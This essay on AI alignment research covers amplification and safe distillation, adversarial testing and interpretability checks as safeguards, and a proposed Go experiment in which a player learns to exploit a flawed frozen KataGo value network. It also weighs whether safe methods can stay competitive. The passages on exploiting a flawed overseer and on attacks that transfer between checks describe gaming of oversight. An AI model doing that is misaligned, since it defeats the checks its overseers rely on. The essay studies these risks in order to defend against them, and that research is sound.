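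Independent checks are the final safeguard. A developer might combine adversarial testing with an inspection of the model's internals, and prevent the main model from querying either one. Attacks that work on one system often work on others, so agreement between checks is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

Researchers could test all of these designs the same way in Go. They would train a new player to reach positions that a frozen KataGo value network rates highly, without telling the player who wins. The network would be a flawed helper, and the real game results would show how much the player exploits it. If the player starts building doomed rings, it has found the flaw. The researchers could then measure how long imitation, a cap on selection, resets or a second value network delays this.

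### Would safe distillation be competitive?

A method that works may still lose to methods that need fewer resources. The reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* who doubted that safe distillation could keep up with unrestricted methods gave OpenAI a 5% chance of using IDA to build an aligned general-purpose agent in at most twice the time an unrestricted one would take. The chance rose to 30% for ten times as long and 60% for a hundred times. These figures assume that distillation uses only supervised learning that has been made safe. The reader concluded that IDA would probably need government help, perhaps including limits on who can buy large amounts of computation.

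Another participant pointed out that this would be hard to settle in time. A safe method might make little progress because the problem is too hard, the approach is wrong, or the work started too early, and optimists can always blame the approach or the timing.

There is some evidence that making a system more robust lowers its performance or requires more computation. DensePure classified 84% of unaltered images correctly in 2022, a level that ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. In Go, nine rounds of adversarial training needed little computation, and roughly 1.6 times as much search would make up for the strength the network lost. These are small increases, but the resulting program still wasn't robust, so nobody knows how much more computation a robust one would need.

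Hubinger thinks imitative amplification might compete well at general decision-making, though probably not at tasks that need fine motor control. A strict overseer could still make it uncompetitive if models rarely pass the check.

The best argument for optimism is that safety may require much less than good play does. A model that does nothing is acceptable in Hubinger's sense, and so is one that makes honest mistakes. Never behaving catastrophically might therefore need little of a model's capacity, whereas KataGo had to never lose a game it could have won in order to withstand its attackers. Christiano thought all three of his techniques were very difficult but saw no convincing reason why any of them must fail. He also expected them to work better in combination.

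Researchers could also test this argument in Go by training a program to meet one easy requirement, such as never losing a group of more than 20 stones, even if it has to give up points. The program could connect its groups early, make two eyes sooner than necessary and capture stones that look dead. If new adversaries couldn't make it violate the requirement, and it remained much stronger than any human, it would seem much more likely that distillation can be made safe without giving up too much capability.
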